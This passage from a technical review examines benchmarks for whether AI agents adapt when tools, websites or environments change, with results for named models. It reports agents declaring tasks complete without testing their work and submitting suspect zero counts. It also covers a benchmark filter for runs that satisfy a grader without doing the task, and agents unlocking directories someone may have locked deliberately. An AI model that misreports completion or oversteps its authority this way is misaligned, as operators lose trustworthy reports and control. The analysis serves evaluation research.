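| A value for each choice | 10 and 1 (outdated) | 10 and 1 (outdated) |
| Expected future states | 1 and 10 (correct) | 10 and 1 (outdated) |
| A model of single steps | 1 and 10 (correct) | 1 and 10 (correct) |

In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as the successor representation predicts. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* considers another explanation that doesn't require a stored table like M, in which a person plans step by step but learns new rewards faster than new transitions. Its simulated learner closes 90% of the gap to a new reward with each experience, but only 30% of the gap to a new transition. In the six rooms, this learner would reverse its preference after seeing the swapped payments once. After seeing the swapped doors once,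 it would still value room 1 at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 and room 2 at 3.7, and would choose wrongly. Seeing the doors a second time would correct its choice. A tester can therefore give an agent more experience of the change to find out whether it is learning slowly or relying on a stored prediction that experience of the later rooms doesn't update.

The distinction matters for choosing tests. If a user starts to prefer shorter meetings, the reward has changed, whereas if the calendar service renames `attendees`, a transition has changed, because the same call now creates an event without participants. An agent that adapts to new user wishes may still fail after the rename. Nobody has shown that language-model agents store procedures in any of these three forms, but a saved script resembles the first, since it records the action but usually not the reasons for it.

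### Taxi routes with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied a detour test to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they trained small transformers from scratch on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a list with the origin, the destination and the turns, such as "north" or "southwest". They trained one model only on shortest paths, another on slightly varied shortest paths, and a third on random walks. The models received only these lists, not the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections.

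The models did very well by the usual measures. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why legal moves are weak evidence that a model knows its environment. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is legal if the column is not full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

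They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. On this test, the model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 out of 1, and the model trained on random walks scored 0.50. Routes that reach different places should allow different continuations. The random-walk model recognised all the continuations that are valid from one place but not the other, while the shortest-path model recognised 20% of them.

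For the detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated lowest, always leaving a valid way to the destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-path model's rides were valid. That fell to 66% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 6% with a 10% chance. Rides in its training data average about 40 tokens, so at 1% per turn, roughly a third of rides would include at least one detour. About a third also failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail. The random-walk model did far better, completing 51% of rides even when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

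The difference shows how much the training data matters. A model trained only on efficient routes has no examples of how to continue after leaving one. An agent whose memory contains only smooth, successful runs may have the same weakness, although the taxi experiment did not test agents.

The following year, the group tested a model by changing its task instead of the route. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted the next positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and asked it to predict the rest. If it had organised its predictions around masses and distances, it should have needed few examples, but it predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted those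 predictions, they found a different law for each set of solar systems, and none of the laws made physical sense.

The same paper offers an explanation based on experiments with the board game Othello. The researchers trained models on game records and then asked them to reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. They seemed to group together different boards that allow the same moves. This grouping is enough to predict legal moves, but it fails when a task depends on something else about the board, such as which player has more pieces.

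This second test allows more retraining than the working definition does, because the researchers fine-tuned the models on the new task. It measures whether earlier learning makes a related task easier. A poor result shows that the model did not apply the intended structure to the new task, but not whether the model lacked that structure or had it and didn't use it.

### When the knowledge is there but goes unused

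Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tested whether the random-walk taxi model knows its environment or only a routine. For each intersection, they looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that marks the taxi's current position. They could read the position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Reading a pattern doesn't show that the model uses it, so they also edited the activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection. The model then chose the right turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the edit.

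The model also represented the streets connecting the intersections. When the researchers activated the pattern for one intersection and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most in 77% of cases and was among the top five in 93%. This is evidence that the model had a largely correct map, although its behaviour under detours had suggested a badly distorted one.

The model failed because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a limited number of dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model picks a turn that would be legal there. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, which almost never happened in training. Repeated detours put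 the taxi in this situation. A single forced turn disturbed the model's internal activity no more than a turn the model chose itself.

Vafa and colleagues had considered whether the model might have a good map but make occasional mistakes. They took correct routes, mislabelled turns at random at the model's error rate, and reconstructed a street map from the result. It looked much more like Manhattan than the map reconstructed from the model's own routes. But the errors in this control were random, whereas a model that mistakes one intersection for another makes systematic errors, so the control does not rule out Beckmann and colleagues' explanation.

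Their most direct evidence comes from a repair. When they continually strengthened the signal for the correct position, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which confirms that weak localisation causes some failures. The increase closes only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so either the repair doesn't fully fix localisation or some failures have other causes.

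The original conclusion that the models have no map seems right for those trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from the model trained on pure shortest paths and 17.1% from the one trained on varied paths. Both models almost always failed the detour test. A model can therefore fail this test either because it has no map or because it loses track of the one it has.

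The objection that failure may reflect poor detection rather than missing knowledge is therefore sound, and it also applies to agents. The model that wrote `attendees` with an outdated history wrote `guests` without one, so it clearly could use the new definition. This changes little for an operator deciding whether to deploy, because the event lacks its participants either way, but it greatly affects the choice of repair. More training on varied routes may supply a missing map, while an agent that already has the right information needs something that makes it use that information at the right moment.

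### Changing which tools work

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* applies the idea to language-model agents in a working harness. In its main experiment, the agent has three groups of five interchangeable scheduling tools, and only one group works at any time. The paper calls switches between groups silent because the agent gets no notice of them. However, a tool that no longer works returns a failure message, which makes these switches easier to detect than the renamed calendar field.

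Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The experimenter then saves the session and continues it in three branches. In one, group A works again. In another, group C works for the first time. In the third, group B keeps working. After another 25 turns, the two branches with a change split again in the same way. All branches from one saved session share the same history, so a difference between them must come from the change or from chance. The unchanged branch shows how the agent would have behaved without a change.

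The table gives the share of turns in which the agent completed its task after the first split, averaged over 16 runs per model.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when it had to adopt a group that had never worked before. MiMo apparently did well in the middle column because it had never given up group A, not because it had adapted. It sent 82% of its tool calls to group A when A worked again, but only 40% to group B when B kept working. A test that restores an earlier version of a service can therefore make an agent seem more adaptable than it is.

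The study describes two routing profiles. In the concentration profile, an agent commits to one group and keeps using it after it stops working. DeepSeek often did this, settling on the working group in some runs and on a failing one in others. In the retention profile, an agent calls the working group but also keeps calling others. GPT-5.5 behaved like this, which is why it completed most tasks.

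The study's main score hides this difference. It multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change:

$$\Phi = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_K$$

An agent that sends half its calls to the right group after each of two changes scores 0.25, even if it completes every task. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14. Much of GPT-5.5's low score has nothing to do with change, since only 52% of its calls went to group B in the control branch, where that group kept working. Redundant calls take time and cost money, but they also protect the agent when a tool fails without warning, so a low score is not always bad.

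The author then added a policy prompt, an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Both models now always included the working group when that group was new. The other two scores changed little, MiMo's from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. Each model had only eight runs with the prompt, but the gains for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek are large.

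The low scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek reflected their default behavior, which one instruction was enough to change. MiMo and Gemini received the same instruction and failure messages but mostly carried on as before. An operator who sees poor adaptation can try such an instruction with little effort, but should then retest the model they are using.

The prompt works only if the agent can see that a call has failed. The calendar service accepted the call with the old field name, so an agent told to reuse whatever last worked would write `attendees` again.

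### Passing by searching everything

An agent can also pass a test without using what it knows. *ScrambleToolBench* gives agents five tasks in a row and 28 tools with meaningless names, such as `fn_x9`. The agent has to learn what each tool does by trying it. In the version with changes, seven of the names move to different tools between tasks.

Across 15 models without added memory, agents completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes when the tools had ordinary names, 32% when the names were meaningless, and 23% when some of those names also moved. The paper's most striking figure, a fall from 93% to 3%, comes from a condition that adds random tool failures and time limits, so it is weak evidence of how well agents adapt to changed names alone. The strongest models mostly passed the test with moving names, with Claude Sonnet 5 completing every episode and Gemini 3.1 Pro completing 90%.

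The models' action counts are more informative than their success rates. With stable names, Gemini took 42 actions in the first task and an average of 10 in the later ones. With moving names, its count fell only from 40 to 29. Sonnet's fell from 50 to 16 with stable names, and from 46 to 37 with moving ones. After names moved, both models still needed over 70% as many actions as in the first task, when they knew nothing about the environment.

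Their notes from earlier tasks contained a shorter way. Suppose the tool for reading files was `a`, the one for listing folders `b` and the one for testing the network `c`. After a change, the agent calls `a` and gets a network test. The network test used to be at `c`, so the agent tries `c` next and gets a folder list. That used to be at `b`, and calling `b` finally reads the file. Each wrong answer points to the next name to try. With seven moved names out of 28 and four tools needed per task, the expected cost of following this chain is

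$$\left(1 - \frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right) \times 6 \approx 4.25$$

extra actions per task. The first factor is the probability that at least one of the four tools has moved, and 6 is the number of extra calls needed to trace a chain of seven. Gemini used about 24 extra actions and Sonnet about 32.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because 4.25 assumes a complete and current list of tools. By the end of the first task, the two models had successfully used only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools. A fairer measure is how often they tried the next name in the chain soon after seeing that a tool had moved. Gemini did so in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10.8% expected from choosing at random among known names. Sonnet did so in 14.1%, compared with 10.6% expected at random. More reasoning made Sonnet's search less wasteful but did not make it follow the chain more often.

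These agents adapted by the working definition, since their behaviour became correct without retraining. But they mostly did so by trial and error, as a newcomer would. Whether that is acceptable depends on the tools. The scrambled tools in the benchmark only look up information, so a wrong call wastes a step. In a company's live systems, an agent that experiments with commands may delete a file or send a message. A test of adaptation should therefore record the number and type of calls as well as final success.

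### How far one pass extends

An agent that handles a renamed field has shown only that it can handle that change, on that service, with the evidence available there. In the six rooms, for example, an agent that stores expected future states chooses correctly however often the payments swap, but wrongly when the doors swap. Testing it only with payment swaps would never reveal this failure.

Adding more tests of the same kind provides limited assurance. If an agent passes tests on 20 independently chosen changes, its true failure rate could still be about 14%, because an agent that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even this bound applies only to changes like the 20 that were tested. The tester should vary the type of change, covering goals, field names, the meanings of values and the order of steps, and include runs in which nothing changes. The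 tester should also choose cases where the old and new methods lead to different stored results. Otherwise, an agent that only repeats its routine will pass if the service accepts both calls.

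## Breaking one assumption under a task the agent can already do

To vary the type of change, a tester has to know which changes matter to the agent. A successful run can help identify them, because it usually relied on conditions that the instruction didn't guarantee. The tester makes one of these conditions false, keeps the rest of the task the same, and checks whether the agent still succeeds.

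### From a successful run to a fair test

Suppose an agent has to count the error lines in a server's log files and save the total in `/workspace/report.txt`. A grading script then checks the number against the right answer. In a successful run, the agent searches the logs with `grep` and writes the file. This approach relies on four assumptions: the logs use the usual text encoding, they are all in the expected folder, `grep` works normally, and the agent can write to `/workspace`.

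The tester breaks the last assumption by making the directory read-only. The instruction and the grading script stay the same, so only the environment differs between the two versions. If the agent now fails more often, the read-only directory is the likely cause.

Before giving the changed task to an agent, the tester runs two solutions on it. The old commands must fail, which confirms that the change has an effect. On Linux, for example, an administrator account can usually write to a directory even if the directory's permissions forbid it, so an agent with such an account might never notice the change. A new solution, which restores write access and then saves the report, must pass. If agents can't restore access and the script accepts the report only in that directory, they will all fail and the tester will learn nothing.

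*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a read-only directory as an example and counts an agent as having adapted if it restores write access. In a company, however, someone may have locked the directory on purpose. An agent that asked before unlocking it would be acting sensibly but would fail the test. It is safer to break assumptions that the agent clearly has the authority to repair, or to state in both versions of the task what the agent may change.

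### Automating the search for assumptions

Singh and colleagues automated this method for agents that type commands into a terminal. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model.

GPT-5.5 first attempts the original task eight times, and the pipeline drops the task if every attempt fails. The model then reads the instruction, the grading script, a reference solution and the records of all eight runs. For each assumption, it notes which runs or solutions relied on it, the evidence for this, why the assumption might stop holding, and what an agent would then have to notice or do differently. In the log example, the command that saved the report would be the evidence that a run relied on the directory being writable.

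The pipeline sorts assumptions, and the changes that break them, into four kinds.

| Kind | What the agent takes for granted | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which information is present, and where | A second file closely resembles the right one |
| Control | Which tools and commands it can use | A familiar command is missing or replaced |
| Constraints | What it is allowed or able to do | A directory becomes read-only |
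| Dynamics | How programs respond to its actions | A new software version sorts results differently |

For each kind that suits the task, GPT-5.5 proposes five changes. Its instructions discourage weak ones, such as moving a file to a place where a single directory listing would reveal it. It then builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution. The pipeline keeps the pair of tasks only if it meets all of these conditions:

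- The new reference solution passes and the old one fails.
- GPT-5.5 solves the changed task in at least one of eight fresh attempts.
- Every successful attempt shows the model adapting to the change.
- No attempt tries to satisfy the grading script without doing the task.

Running the scripts settles the first two conditions, and GPT-5.5 judges the other two from the records of the attempts. From the remaining pairs, the researchers drew 140 based on tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2, three existing collections of terminal tasks. They also used the pipeline to produce training tasks.

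### Three versions of each task

Besides the original and the changed version, each pair has a disclosed version. Its environment is the changed one, but the instruction now describes exactly what is unusual, without suggesting how to deal with it. If P_base, P_novel and P_disc are an agent's success rates on the original, changed and disclosed versions, the adaptation gap is P_base − P_novel, as before. The disclosed version adds two measures:

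$$\text{disclosure gain} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}} \qquad \text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{disclosure gain}}{\text{adaptation gap}}$$

For example, an agent might solve 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed tasks, and 81% of the changed tasks when told about the change at the start. Its adaptation gap is 30 points and its disclosure gain is 21, so its recovery fraction is 21/30, or 0.7. The other 9 points are failures that disclosure doesn't prevent.

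The agents in these tests had no memory of the original task, so an assumption such as "I can write to my working directory" came from the model's training. AGNI therefore runs the no-experience arm of the three-arm comparison in two environments. Its gap measures how well an agent copes when a habit stored in its weights stops working, but not the damage done by outdated notes or scripts. To measure that damage, an operator can run the same pairs with the agent's memory or skill library on and then off.

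### Results for seven models

Singh and colleagues gave seven models the same harness and five attempts at each task. On the Endless Terminals set, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The drop was smaller on TB-Lite (63.6% to 37.6%) and smallest on Terminal-Bench 2 (56.2% to 39.8%). The table shows the Endless Terminals results, and its last column divides the gap by the original success rate.

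| Model | Original | Changed | Gap in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |

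The share of original success lost is useful because an agent that solves few of the original tasks can only have a small gap. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 solved 21.1% of the original tasks and had a gap of 14.3 points, so it lost two thirds of its success. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger gap, 29.3 points, but lost only 39% of its success. Comparing the gaps alone would make Mistral-Large-3, the weaker model, look more adaptable.

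The models' ranking also changes between the two versions. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but fell more than 12 points behind them on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B led Grok-4.20 by 6.7 points before the change and trailed it by 6.1 afterwards. An operator who chooses a model by its success on familiar tasks may therefore pick the one that copes worse with change.

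The first reversal is weaker evidence than the second. The researchers selected the final tasks to balance difficulty, which they measured partly by how much each change hurt GPT-5.4-mini, so the selection helped determine the size of that model's gap. They didn't use GPT-OSS-120B or Grok-4.20 in the selection, so the second reversal doesn't have this problem.

Selection also affects the averages. The pipeline discards every change that leaves the old reference solution working, and its instructions call for changes that lower the success of less careful agents. The drop of 30.7 points is therefore an estimate of the effect of a change that breaks something the agent relies on. The average drop across real updates would be smaller, because many of them break nothing. Requiring GPT-5.5 to succeed at least once in eight attempts lowers the measured drop, because it removes the changes that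 this model could not handle. It also favours GPT-5.5 in the comparison.

There is little evidence that the tests are unfair to the other models, even though the assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs. Across all models and sets, agents used the changed component in 91% to 99% of their runs on changed tasks, and at most 2.7% of the successful runs avoided it. It is less clear whether the changes resemble real ones. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of them at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could arise in practice, but it had also generated them.

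### More reasoning, and advance warning

More reasoning before each step helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap shrank by only 3.9 points, so most of the improvement came from getting better at the tasks in general. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort. Operators therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make an agent more adaptable.

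The disclosed version, which warned agents about the change in advance, recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The agents were therefore able to close most of the gap once they knew what had changed.

The 71.7% recovery fraction combines several benefits of a warning. A warning helps the agent notice the change, and it also spares the agent from working out the cause of an error and from abandoning a half-finished plan. The figure is therefore not the share of changes that agents failed to notice. The warnings were also unusually good, because each described the one change that mattered. A real release note may list dozens of changes, and there may be no note when an outside provider makes a silent change.

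### From the first sign to a new method

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the Endless Terminals runs to find out where agents went wrong when given no warning. In the case of the read-only directory, an agent has observed the change when its screen shows a permission error, recognised it when it treats the error as unexpected, and diagnosed it when it identifies the directory as read-only. It has revised its method when a new approach gets past the obstacle. Completing the task is a further step, which the grading script checks.

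| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the method successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models detected that something was wrong equally often. GPT-5.5 then nearly always found the cause and a way around it, while Grok-4.20 often repeated what had just failed. Grok-4.20 did this at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such repeat, Grok-4.20's next step was another repeat in 45% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

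Some of Grok-4.20's failures had little to do with the change. In runs where it diagnosed the problem and revised its method, it completed the task 64% of the time, not far below its 71.9% on the original tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 96% of such runs, compared with 97.0% on the original tasks. After adapting to the change, each model seems to have performed roughly as usual, although the tasks on which a model adapts may be easier than the rest.

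The agents were less successful when they got past the obstacle without identifying its cause. GPT-5.5 completed 68% of these tasks, and Grok-4.20 completed 20%. A lucky workaround may fix one symptom but leave the cause to interfere again later, though the lower rates could also occur because these tasks were harder.

The same model can fix a problem in one run and fail to fix it in another. In one task, GPT-5.4-mini had to pack two log files into an archive and then extract one of them. The researchers had added a setting that made the archiving program put `raw/` before every file name, so extracting the file by its expected name failed. In one run, the agent suspected an inherited setting, removed it, rebuilt the archive and checked the names. In another, it saw the wrong names, ran the same command again and stopped without fixing the error.

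Some changes in the collection produce no error message, unlike an archive that won't open. In one, the log files use a different text encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between letters, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 flagged the zero counts as suspicious but repeated the same search and submitted zeros anyway. In another run on the same task, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the bytes, identified the encoding and found the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8.

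In another task, the agent had to build a login service. A setting in the changed environment pointed the service to a missing file, so the program built normally but crashed when started. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched the program, read the error and fixed the cause. In another, it checked only that the program file existed and declared the task complete. It never saw evidence of the change in that run, because the error would have appeared only if it had tested its work. The researchers mark changes that only such a test can reveal, but they don't report a separate success rate for them. The overall results are therefore weak evidence of how the seven models would handle a change like the renamed calendar field.

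GPT-5.5 assigned the stage labels, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. The model judged its own runs as well as its competitors', and it was told what the change was and whether the run had passed. Its instructions required evidence from the agent's visible reasoning, commands or command output. An agent that explains little may therefore seem to diagnose less than it does. This could affect Grok-4.20, which ran in a mode without extended reasoning. Grok-4.20 did cope worse, since it completed fewer tasks and that result doesn't depend on the judge, but the exact stage at which it fell behind is less certain.

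### Saved skills on changed websites

AGNI tests habits that a model learned in training. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests agents that save skills on one version of a website and then work on another version. Its 355 tasks use three self-hosted systems: GitLab for managing software projects, Magento for running online shops, and WordPress for publishing websites.

Four things stay the same in every version of a task. These invariants are the goal, the objects it concerns (such as a particular order or article), the functions needed to complete it, and the criteria for success. The researchers also checked by hand that every task had a working solution under each condition. They then changed the website in three ways:

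- **Contextual shift** replaces the site with a different version or design. GitLab moves from version 12.0 to 16.0 and Magento from 1.9 to 2.4, while WordPress gets a new theme. Menus, pages and buttons may be in new places.
- **Perceptual shift** alters fonts, spacing and button styles, along with the labels in the page's code that agents use to find elements.
- **Execution shift** opens a window over the page that blocks every click until the agent closes it. It appears once per task.

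The paper evaluates four skill-learning methods running on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It reports average success rates of 40.97% in what it calls the base view, 35.23% with perceptual shift and 18.69% with execution shift. The average number of steps rose from 8.5 in the base view to 9.4 with perceptual shift and 12.0 with execution shift.

The base view combines the original site with the new version, so it already includes contextual shift. Averaging the four methods' results separately for each condition shows the effect of the new version.

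| | No further shift | With perceptual shift | With execution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version where the agent learned its skills | 46% | 41% | 22% |
| New version or theme | 36% | 29% | 15% |

Moving to the new version lowered performance by about 11 points, twice as much as perceptual shift did on the original version. The blocking window lowered it far more than either, but it doesn't make a skill outdated. A skill for filtering orders is still correct while a window covers the page, and the same clicks work again once the agent closes the window. The failure shows that the agent handles interruptions badly, so rewriting the skill would be the wrong repair, and the 18.69% figure shouldn't count as evidence of how harmful outdated skills are.

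Even the drop on the new version is hard to blame on the skills, because two of the four methods rarely used them. ASI averaged 0.16 skill calls per task and WALT averaged 0.09, so at least 84% of ASI's tasks and 91% of WALT's involved no stored skill. SkillWeaver averaged 1.35 calls per task. AWM puts written workflows into the prompt, so it has no calls to count. The main comparison also lacks an agent without skills. It shows how agents with skill libraries perform on changed websites, but not whether their failures come from outdated skills or from the ordinary difficulty of an unfamiliar page.

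Chen and colleagues examined records of individual runs on Magento tasks that ASI, running on GPT-5 mini, had solved in the original condition but failed after a shift. One task asked for the total value of the last five completed orders. On the old version, the agent opened the list of orders and found the answer in five steps. On the new version, it went straight to the reporting step and gave an outdated figure after a single action. The agent used all its allowed steps in only 6 of the 13 such failures on the new version, compared with 26 of the 29 with the blocking window. An operator who looks only for agents that get stuck would therefore miss many of the failures on the new version.

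### Choosing an action that can work now

Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, MPCR (Masked Prior-Guided Candidate Reranking), that leaves the skill library unchanged. At each step, the agent proposes up to two actions, each either a saved skill or a single operation such as a click. MPCR checks the current page for evidence that each action can work, and a language model then ranks the options. The agent uses the result of the chosen action when making its next decision.

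With GPT-5 mini and a fixed library of ASI's skills, average success rose from 37.90% to 41.26%, a gain of 3.4 percentage points, or 8.87% in relative terms. The largest gain came with the blocking window on the original version, where success rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. On the new version without further shift, it rose only from 42.8% to 43.3%.

Averaged over the three conditions for each version, the method gained 4.8 points on the version where the agent had learned its skills and 1.9 points on the new one. It seems to improve the choice of actions in general but to help less with skills that a redesign has made outdated. This is plausible because ranking can't help if none of the proposed actions suits the new page.

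The paper supports the idea with a mathematical guarantee for an idealised algorithm, SWOP (Sliding-Window Optimistic Prior-Guided Planning). SWOP starts from the preferences that a skill library gives the agent and adjusts them using the results of the most recent W episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. To measure its performance over K episodes, Chen and colleagues compare it in each episode with the best policy for the environment as it is at that moment. The sum of the differences is called dynamic regret:

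$$\text{DynReg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_k^{\star} - V_k^{\text{SWOP}}\right)$$

Here V_k* is the value that the best policy would achieve in episode k, and V_k^SWOP is the value that SWOP achieves.

The guarantee depends on the total change in the environment, written V_K. For each pair of consecutive episodes, V_K adds the largest change in any reward and H times the largest total change in any action's outcome probabilities, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Suppose an action that always led to one page now always leads to another. The old page's probability falls from 1 to 0 and the new page's rises from 0 to 1, a total change of 2, so this update adds 2H to V_K.

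The choice of W involves a compromise. A short window contains few observations, which makes the estimates noisy, while a long one includes results from before the last change. Leaving out constants and the size of the problem, the two errors add up to

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{W}} + W\,V_K$$

They balance when W is about (K/V_K)^(2/3), and substituting this value gives regret of order K^(2/3) V_K^(1/3). The paper adds 1 to V_K so that the formula also covers an environment that never changes:

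$$\text{DynReg}(K) \le \tilde{O}\!\left(K^{2/3}(V_K+1)^{1/3}\right)$$

The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the bound holds with high probability. The bound divided by K shrinks towards zero as long as V_K grows more slowly than K, so SWOP would eventually approach the performance of the best policy if a single update were followed by a long stable period.

The theorem assumes a finite number of page states, a fixed set of actions, and changes that occur only between episodes. The initial preferences must give every action a nonzero probability, and choosing W requires knowing V_K in advance. Regret is measured against a policy that is penalized for departing from the initial preferences, so an agent with zero regret may still fall short of the highest possible success rate.

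For silent changes, the most important assumption is that SWOP observes an accurate reward after each action. If the calendar agent counts an accepted call as a reward, its estimates won't reflect the missing guests, and it will keep writing `attendees` no matter how many episodes it completes. Only a read-back would give it the accurate reward that the theorem assumes.

The bound also grows with the size of the problem. In full, it contains the factor H^(5/3) S^(2/3) A^(1/3), where S is the number of states and A the largest number of actions available in any state. With 10 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, this factor is about 10,000. An agent can earn a reward of at most 10 in such an episode, so the bound falls below that maximum only after roughly a billion episodes, even if nothing ever changes. The guarantee doesn't cover MPCR, which doesn't estimate rewards or transitions the way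 SWOP does. The evidence for MPCR is the measured gain of 3.4 points.

### Sequences of versions

Other benchmarks start from an environment's history rather than a successful run. TimeWarp (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests web agents on versions of an interface from different times. According to Chen and colleagues, it mainly measures an agent's general robustness, whereas their own benchmark tests whether skills from one version still work on the next.

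*The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) introduces ProEvolve, a program that generates a series of versions of an environment. It represents the environment as a graph of its tools, data and data formats. It adds capabilities to a starting version, then reorganises the ways to reach them, and finally removes some. Its main environment is an online shop with 1,000 products, 50 invented users and 51 tools at the start. Unlike a single pair of versions, a series can show whether an agent that adapted to one update carries an outdated method into the next.

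AGNI keeps only tasks that the agent can still complete, so an agent that never gives up loses nothing by persisting. But if a service withdraws the function that a procedure needs, the right response may be to tell the user that the task is no longer possible. A test for deployment should include some impossible tasks and give credit for accurately reporting that they can't be done, because an agent that always looks for a workaround may falsely claim success or alter something it should have left alone.

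## Finding out whether the change was missed, or noticed and ignored

Tests in a changed environment show whether an agent fails, but the right repair depends on why it fails. Suppose the calendar agent has again created an event without participants. The harness may have supplied a saved copy of the old tool definition, so the name `guests` never reached the model. Or the current definition may have been in the prompt, but the agent didn't notice that it differed from its earlier call. Or the agent may have noticed the difference and used `attendees` anyway, perhaps because it trusted a note in its memory more than the definition.

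Supplying the current definition helps only if the agent didn't already have it. If the agent overlooked the new name, it needs something that draws its attention to the change. If it trusted the note instead, it needs a rule about which source to follow.

| What went wrong | What to look for in the record of the run | Comparison that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was missing | The new name appears nowhere in the text the model received before the wrong call | Repeat the run from just before the call, adding the current definition as an ordinary tool result |
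| The agent didn't recognise the evidence | The new name is in that text, but nothing the agent writes or does responds to it | Add a neutral request to check whether anything seen so far affects the next step |
| The agent recognised the evidence but didn't act on it | The agent mentions the difference, or does something that depends on it, and still uses the old method | Leave the evidence as it is and add a rule about which source takes precedence |

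In each case, a higher success rate after the addition supports the diagnosis. The tester should run each comparison several times, and also repeat the run with nothing added, because the same agent can fail on one run and succeed on the next. The additions should be as small as possible, unlike those in AGNI's disclosed tasks, which both supply the evidence and mark it as important.

### Evidence that never reaches the model

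A text search can show whether evidence of the change was missing, but it has to cover the exact text the model received. A list of retrieved documents or a log of a command's output may include material that the harness or the agent removed before the model saw it.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found real cases of this in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. They studied outdated lines in instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which a coding agent's harness loads at the start of every session. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. In 64 of 80 runs with this line, agents made at least one call at the old location that ran no tests, and the harness flagged none of these calls as an error. The agents had piped the output through a second program to shorten it, and the harness registered only that program's success. In 16 of its 38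 runs that used the old location, Claude Haiku 5.5 also discarded the error message, so it never reached the model. In all 40 of its runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did receive a message that the folder was missing.

To confirm that the line caused the problem, the researchers ran the same tasks with the line corrected and with it removed. Agents used the old test location in 78 of 80 runs with the outdated line, in none with the corrected line and in one with no line. Reading the agents' own text would not have revealed the cause. Across this project and a second one with an outdated procedure, agents used an old location in 133 runs but cited the instruction file beforehand in only 2.

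The agents nearly always found the right location within a few steps and fixed the bug, so the outdated lines added some work but hardly lowered the success rate. The study covers three lines and two models from one company, which is too few to estimate how often such lines cause trouble elsewhere.

### The current fact next to an obsolete one

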